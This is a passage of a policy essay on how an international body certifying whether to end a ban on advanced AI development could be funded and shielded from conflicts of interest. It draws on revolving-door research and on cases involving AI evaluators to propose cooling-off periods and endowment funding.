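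The body should accept no donations, including free computing, from anyone. Donors with AI shares might be acceptable for an evaluator whose work other groups can repeat, but not for a certifying body. A foundation that pays for campaigns to keep the ban would also be unacceptable.

### Where the money could come from

The table compares six sources, including philanthropy, which some founders might consider if governments were slow to pay.

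| Source | Example | Who could reduce it | Likely effect of a ban on AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | Most government agencies | The legislature, usually every year | None directly |
| Fees on the regulated | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC); FDA | The legislature, or firms that leave the industry | Fees for new projects stop |
| Compulsory levy | Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | The government body that approves the budget | Depends on what the levy is based on |
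| Contributions assessed on states | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Any large state that doesn't pay | None directly |
| Philanthropy | METR | Any large donor | Donors may lose interest, or give more to influence the outcome |
| Pooled industry fund | The plan by Koivula and Tlaie | The companies, if joining is voluntary | Falls with spending on AI |

If general taxation paid for the body, it would not depend on AI companies or campaigners for money. But legislators could cut its budget in any annual vote, and the government might withhold money they had approved. In 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved, while a lawsuit over the money continued. Setting the body's budget for ten years at a time would reduce the risk from budget votes, because a government in office for four years would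 have only a 40% chance of holding the renewal vote.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to recover nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates, and an operating reactor pays roughly $5 million a year. Congress still decides how much the agency can spend, so the fees don't free it from politics. When reactors close, the remaining ones have to cover more of the cost, and in 2019 Congress limited how far their annual fees could rise.

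Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million for each major application, whether or not the agency approves the drug, so no single payment rewards a favourable decision. But the fee programme expires every five years, and before Congress renews it the FDA negotiates targets with the industry, including how quickly it will review applications. If AI developers negotiated with a certifying body in this way, they could ask for a decision within ten months, even if reviewing the evidence took three years.

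The PCAOB's levy is harder to turn into influence. Congress created the board in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Public companies provide most of its money, each paying according to its market value, and the audit firms pay only a small part. A public company can't lower its bill by complaining about an inspection, and usually has no interest in the result. The Securities and Exchange Commission still approves the board's budget, so the levy doesn't protect it from a hostile government.

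Treaty bodies often divide their costs among member states using the United Nations scale, under which the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. Either country could leave a certifying body short of money by paying late, and a reserve would reduce the pressure this puts on the body. If the body spent $200 million a year and held three years' spending in reserve, it could cover the American share of $44 million a year for more than 13 years, or the American and Chinese shares together for about seven.

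Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that each leading company would pay $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them after a set period with one company.

The plan would deal with much of the problem in Gujarat, where each plant rewarded its own auditor, because a company that paid into the pool couldn't reward its assessor or hire a friendlier one. But when the decision was whether to end the ban, nearly all the contributors would want the same result, and pooling their money would not remove that shared interest. If membership were voluntary, they could also leave the pool together.

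### The body's own stake in the ban

If the certifying body's income depends on its decision, money can also influence that decision even if no outsider is trying to influence it.

Application fees would give the body a financial reason to end the ban. If it charged $5 million to review each request to train a large model, it would earn nothing while the ban lasted. If it certified that development could resume and then received twenty requests a year, it would earn $100 million annually. A levy on AI investment would have a similar effect. If five companies each spent $60 billion a year, a 0.05% levy would raise $150 million, but only $30 million if the ban cut that spending by 80%. The body would then have the least money during the ban, when it most needed to examine the evidence.

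A levy on sales of existing AI services would be more reliable, because under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement people could keep using current systems. The revenue would still depend on the ban. Sales might grow while the ban protected established companies from new competitors, or decline as customers lost interest in ageing products.

Tax money that stopped when the ban ended would give the body the opposite incentive. Suppose an analyst earns $200,000 a year and would need a year to find similar work. A certificate that closed the body would cost her a year's pay. Even if she didn't deliberately exaggerate a danger, she could easily decide that one more study was necessary. Together, 200 such analysts would have $40 million at stake, enough to affect what evidence reached the members.

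A year's severance pay would cover that loss, at a one-off cost of $40 million, but it wouldn't replace the standing of working for an important institution. Giving the body work to do after either decision, such as checking that developers kept to the certificate's conditions, would be better. Its budget and staff numbers should stay the same for, say, five years after a vote, so that nobody could expect a larger department or an early redundancy from the result. Any fines should go to national treasuries, because a body that kept them would profit from finding violations.

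An endowment would be the simplest way to separate the body's income from its decision. AI companies could fund it through a compulsory one-off charge before the ban took effect, while they still had the money and the investors. Once they had paid, they could neither withhold the money nor offer more. An endowment of $5 billion that earned 4% a year after inflation would provide $200 million a year indefinitely. The $5 billion is about 0.5% of Anthropic's valuation alone, although a valuation isn't cash and the companies might need several years to pay.

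The trustees would have to keep the endowment out of AI companies, chip makers and broad share funds that contain them, because otherwise a certificate allowing development to resume would make the body richer. A legislature could still seize the money by law, so a treaty should place it under the control of several states. If the body closed, any remaining money should go to a purpose fixed in advance, not back to the companies that paid.

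An endowed body could also waste money for years without anyone noticing, because no legislature would review its budget. It should publish its accounts and have them audited under the rules that worked in Gujarat. A lottery would choose the audit firm, the body couldn't change the firm's fee, and a second firm would recheck part of the work.

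## What limits should apply to moves between the body, AI firms and safety organisations?

Even if the body's budget is secure, its members could want jobs with the organisations their decision affects. The usual protection is a cooling-off period, a fixed time that must pass before someone can move between the body and an interested party, in either direction. This slows the "revolving door" of staff between regulators and the organisations they judge.

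People already move between AI firms, safety organisations and government oversight. Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI, founded the non-profit from which METR grew, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. Neither career is evidence that anyone did a favour, and people with such careers have much of the knowledge that the certifying body would need.

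Limits can apply when someone joins the body, while she serves and after she leaves. Entry limits deal with loyalty to a former employer or a grudge against it. Limits during service deal mainly with job offers. Exit limits stop a former member from using her contacts for a new employer, and make a future job less valuable to her while she is still voting.

### Leniency to win a job, or rigour to show skill

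The founder in Bak-Coleman's imagined case gets a job offer at four times his salary while assessing his old company, so he writes a favourable report and takes the job. This fits what economists call the rent-seeking hypothesis, that regulators go easy on companies that might hire them. The competing human capital hypothesis is that employers want people who know the rules and enforce them well, so an ambitious regulator has a reason to be tough.

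Moves from the FDA to industry are common. *Future jobs of FDA's haematology-oncology reviewers* (Bien and Prasad, 2016) traced 55 FDA staff who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 had gone on to work or consult for the drug industry. In 2018 the journal *Science* looked at 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on 28 approved drugs and then left for other jobs. Of these, 11 worked or consulted for companies they had recently regulated. These counts can't show which hypothesis is right, because they don't show whether the people who left had reviewed drugs more leniently than colleagues who stayed.

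Studies of credit-rating analysts offer better evidence, because several agencies often rate the same company. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings but not those of other companies, so they were probably not just generous raters.

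Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when those firms were recruiting. Examiners can become more lenient without a job offer, so a rule that covers only formal job talks would miss part of the problem.

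The best-known evidence for the human capital hypothesis comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases over misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who later joined private law firms had been tougher than those who didn't, though there were some signs of leniency in subgroups, including lawyers based in Washington.

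Elisabeth Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* (2020) found that analysts who later moved to investment banks had generally rated securities more accurately than colleagues who rated similar ones at the same time. This is compatible with the Cornaggias' and Xia's result. Banks may want to hire accurate analysts, and an analyst who rates other companies accurately may still overrate the one that is about to hire her.

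Much of the difference probably comes from who gains when an official is tough. When an SEC lawyer wins hard cases, companies fear the agency more and pay law firms more for a good defence. Her next employer is usually not the company she sued. A member of the certifying body who voted to keep the ban would show her skill to developers that still couldn't use it. If she voted to end the ban, every developer would start recruiting at once. The human capital hypothesis is therefore a weak reason to relax the limits on voting members.

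A tough record could help the body's technical staff in particular to get their next jobs, as it seems to have helped many SEC lawyers. An analyst who finds a flaw in a developer's test for deception, for example, has shown a skill that the developer's own safety team would pay for.

Future jobs could also influence the conditions that the body attaches to a certificate. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) found that more American bank regulators left for the private sector in periods of intense enforcement, which doesn't fit a simple exchange of leniency for jobs. The paper suggests that regulators may instead favour complicated rules, because expertise in those rules makes them more valuable to employers. Members of the certifying body could likewise write conditions so complicated that AI firms would need to hire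 a former member to explain them.

### What existing rules prohibit

The main American limit on former federal officials, section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, mostly restricts whom they may contact, and leaves them free to choose their employer. It has several parts:

- A former official may never contact federal officials on someone else's behalf, with intent to influence them, about a particular matter involving specific parties in which she took part personally and substantially.
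- If such a matter was only pending under her official responsibility during her last year, the ban lasts two years.
- A former senior official may not contact her old agency for one year to seek official action on any matter for someone else.
- For the most senior officials, such as cabinet secretaries, this last ban lasts two years and also covers senior officials in other agencies.

A member of a US certifying body could therefore vote to end the ban, resign and start work at an AI company the next day. The permanent restriction might not apply, because a decision about a whole industry may not involve specific parties. The one-year restriction would probably stop her from phoning her former colleagues, but she could still tell the company's staff which arguments had persuaded those colleagues and which had failed.

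Bank examiners face a stricter rule. A senior examiner who has overseen a particular bank for at least two of her last 12 months in the job may not accept pay from that bank, as an employee or a consultant, for one year after leaving. This stops the bank from immediately rewarding her leniency with paid work. But she could join a rival bank at once, so a similar rule for the certifying body would have to cover every developer.

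The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, puts the burden on the organisations. An accounting firm may not audit a public company if the company's chief executive, chief financial officer, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. A company that hires someone from its audit team into one of these posts too soon has to find another accounting firm, so it has its own reason to wait.

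The Act also requires the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit to step down after five consecutive years with a client, and the SEC's rules bar them from returning for another five. The accounting firm can keep the client, so it remains financially dependent on the company. Rotation would suit the certifying body's inspectors, because an inspector who had spent five years with one developer could move to another without leaving the body.

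The European Food Safety Authority, whose scientists advise the EU on risks such as pesticides and food additives, restricts who can join its scientific panels. Its 2017 independence policy bars people who, in the previous two years, worked for, consulted for or advised a company on matters within the panel's mandate. Panel members also may not hold investments in the businesses the authority deals with, and industry may supply no more than 25% of the research budget they manage. Campaigners objected that an expert who had recently advised a company on a subject outside the panel's mandate could still join. The certifying body has only one subject, so its rule could cover the whole AI industry without much argument over what counts as related work.

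In 2008 the head of the authority's unit on genetically modified organisms left for Syngenta, which sells genetically modified seeds, and the European Ombudsman later criticised the authority for not handling the move properly. EU officials must tell their institution about any job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job is related to their last three years of work and could harm the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions.

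The certifying body's limits on job moves should be set in its founding law, because anyone who can waive a limit can make it worthless. In January 2017 President Trump ordered his appointees to promise not to lobby their former agencies for five years after leaving. On his last night in office in January 2021, he cancelled the order and released them from the promise. A clause in members' contracts would be weaker than a law, partly because California, where several leading AI companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop people from taking a job.

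### Job talks and former staff in AI evaluation

A METR evaluator discussed a job with Anthropic during the 2026 assessment of the company. METR disclosed the talks, but Bak-Coleman's account doesn't establish when they began, who started them, or whether METR changed the evaluator's duties. Talks that began in the last week, after the team had settled its findings, would matter much less than talks that began in the first week.

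The work lasted about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees. The company was also preparing for an initial public offering, possibly the largest ever, so a new employee with equity could have had a personal interest in how investors received the report.

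METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that a public risk report from Anthropic "overall understates the level of acceleration", even though the company's chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. These critical findings are some evidence that the job talks didn't soften the result. But outsiders can't see the drafts, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

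A former employee's feelings about a company can also bias her judgement in either direction. The researcher Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 and joined METR. Bak-Coleman notes that METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed OpenAI among other companies, credits him under "Evaluations and infrastructure". The assessment period began about five months after he left OpenAI. WIRED reported that he had told colleagues on leaving that OpenAI's economic research team was under growing pressure to act as the company's advocate. A reader might expect him to be lenient because he used to work there, or harsh because of what he reportedly said when he left.

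A one-year entry limit would have kept him off the OpenAI part of that assessment, and readers would not have needed to consider which way he leaned. The same limit should apply to people a company has dismissed. The three safety researchers who lost their jobs at OpenAI in October 2026 could give the certifying body valuable evidence, but OpenAI could reasonably object if one of them voted on the company's future a few months later.

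AI companies have begun to write limits on job moves into their agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "Conflict disclosures & cool off periods" among the protocols for the four groups working inside the company. Transluce doesn't mention a cooling-off period in its summary of the pilot's terms, and Apollo Research's published conflict rules don't mention past jobs or talks about future ones.

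If a company and its evaluator set a cooling-off period by contract, they could also agree to shorten it when the company wants to hire an assessor. A certifying body could avoid this by publishing the period, applying it to everyone and giving developers no say in exceptions.

OpenAI's reported interest in buying Goodfire, which thezvi mentions, raises the same problem on a larger scale. If a developer offered to buy a laboratory that tested evidence for the certifying body, the laboratory's founders and any employees with shares could profit from staying on good terms with that developer. The body's contracts should require the laboratory to report any takeover approach at once and to hand its current tests to another laboratory if it doesn't reject the offer.

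### Limits while a member serves

Federal employees who file public financial disclosures must notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate a job outside government, and must stay out of matters that affect the possible employer. A member of the certifying body could not do her job under such a recusal, so she should not negotiate with any interested organisation while she holds her seat. If she wants to work for one, she should resign before discussing a job, and the exit limit would then apply.

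She can't stop companies from approaching her, however, and the patent study suggests that the prospect of a job can matter before anyone makes an offer. Members should report every approach within three days, even a casual remark at a conference that a company would love to have them. The body should publish the organisation's name after a short delay. Developers and campaign groups should have a duty not to make such approaches. Otherwise a company could offer jobs to the members it expected to vote against it, hoping that one would resign.

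Paid work outside the body creates similar problems on a smaller scale. A full-time certifying body could copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ban on other jobs. A member could still teach or publish research, as long as she took no fees from an interested organisation. The rules should ban speaking fees specifically, because a company could pay $50,000 for an hour's talk without asking for anything in return. A ban on outside pay would cost some candidates a lot, which is a reason to pay members well.

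When someone leaves the body for a developer, the body should review her past work. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, if an analyst goes to work for a company she helped to rate in the previous year, the rating agency must review whether the conflict influenced the rating and revise it if necessary. The certifying body could similarly repeat the tests that a departing analyst had run on her new employer's models. A second analyst might need a few weeks to repeat a test, but the check is worth that time before a vote. A member's vote is harder to review, because it is a judgement about all the evidence together.

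### Should the same limits cover safety organisations?

AI developers would probably insist that limits on their staff also apply to staff of safety organisations. They could argue that a member of the body who hoped to lead a campaign group might vote to keep the ban in order to impress its board.

Safety organisations can also be a route into industry. For example, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025. If the exit limit covered only developers, a member could spend a year at a friendly non-profit before moving to a company, or advise the company through the non-profit in the meantime. If campaigners could join the panel immediately while engineers had to wait two years, it would also be much easier to dismiss a refusal to certify as the work of a packed panel.

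There are also good arguments against treating safety organisations and AI firms equally. A job with a safety organisation is usually a smaller reward than one with a developer. The studies of FDA reviewers, rating analysts and patent examiners measured moves to companies, so they provide no direct evidence about non-profits. Excluding safety staff would also remove many of the people who have studied the dangers without working for a developer. The pool of experts is already small, so the body could end up with members who know little about either side's evidence.

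Safety organisations are also hard to define. A university centre that studies alignment, a think tank that has published one paper in favour of a pause and a group that buys advertisements for the ban might all call themselves safety organisations. METR is hard to classify too, because it depends on companies' cooperation. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR says it tried not to invite salient comparisons between companies. A commenter on the report's summary said METR acknowledged in a footnote that it had held back unflattering claims to preserve working relationships. Someone who planned to return to METR after serving on the certifying body could have reasons to please the developers, whatever METR's mission.

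Defining the limits by an organisation's stake would be more workable. The limits should cover any organisation that develops advanced AI, sells chips or evaluation services to those that do, or has campaigned for or against the ban. Waiting periods should be the same for all of them. A university alignment researcher would face no waiting period unless one of these organisations had paid her. A volunteer who once signed a letter wouldn't face one either, because opinions should be considered in the appointment process.

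This rule would exclude some safety staff whose financial incentives are modest, though they could still testify.

 

### One, two or five years

The revolving-door studies compare people who moved with people who stayed, so they can't show how long a cooling-off period needs to be. A rough calculation can at least illustrate the body's options. Suppose a developer would pay a departing member $1 million a year more than her next-best job for four years, or $4 million extra in total. If each year of waiting makes the money worth 10% less to her and brings a 30% chance that the company loses interest, the expected value of the extra pay falls to 63% (0.9 × 0.7) of its previous level with each year she has to wait.

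The table also gives the cost of paying people during the period, assuming 11 members who earn $300,000 and serve single twelve-year terms (about 0.9 leave each year) and 100 senior staff who earn $250,000 and leave after 15 years (about 6.7 each year).

| Cooling-off period after leaving | Value of the job to the member | Yearly cost of paid leave, members | Yearly cost of paid leave, senior staff |
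|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.0 million | $0 | $0 |
| One year | $2.5 million | $0.3 million | $1.7 million |
| Two years | $1.6 million | $0.6 million | $3.3 million |
| Five years | $0.4 million | $1.4 million | $8.3 million |

These figures are invented, but they reflect a real pay gap. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The top of the US government's general pay scale is just under $200,000. With a gap that large, most of the temptation remains after a one-year cooling-off period. After two years, the reward is still worth more than five years of the member's salary.

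A five-year exit limit would therefore suit voting members. Only about one would leave each year, so paying former members in full for all five years would cost less than 1% of a $200 million budget. For staff, two years is a better compromise. They don't vote, the body would need to recruit far more of them, and the evidence that ambition can make people more rigorous applies better to their work. A young engineer might accept two years away from the industry on full pay, but not five.

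Paid leave has precedents in politics and in the AI industry. Former European commissioners can receive 40% to 65% of their salary, depending on how long they served, for up to two years, and restrictions on their new jobs last for the same two years. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was paying some staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. That practice would make it hard for the company to argue that the same arrangement is unreasonable for a regulator.

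Some members would resign after six months if they could then collect five years' pay, so paid leave could instead build up at six months for each year served, while the restriction stayed at five years. Founding members who drew terms of only one or two years should get the full amount, because they wouldn't have chosen to leave early. Members should be free to take university or other unconnected jobs during the restriction. Reducing their leave pay by half of what they earned would save money and still make work worthwhile.

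Losing the leave pay wouldn't deter someone with a $4 million offer. The law could borrow from Sarbanes-Oxley and penalise the employer, for example by suspending the body's review of any application from a developer that hired a former member too early. A campaign group that did the same could lose its right to question witnesses for a year.

A five-year limit would be too long for people joining the body. Someone who left an AI company five years before December 2026 would have left before the release of ChatGPT and missed most of the methods the body has to judge. A two-year limit, like the European food authority's, would let the body recruit people with more recent knowledge. Entry limits are also less necessary because new members would already have sold their shares, and the appointment rules can cap how many members come from developers or safety organisations.

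Expertise should go out of date more slowly once a ban is in force, since nobody could legally train more advanced systems. The two-year wait would cause the most difficulty at the start, when company researchers whose training programmes the ban had just closed could not join the panel. The founding members could still question them as witnesses from the first week, and the researchers could apply for the seats that opened in the third year.
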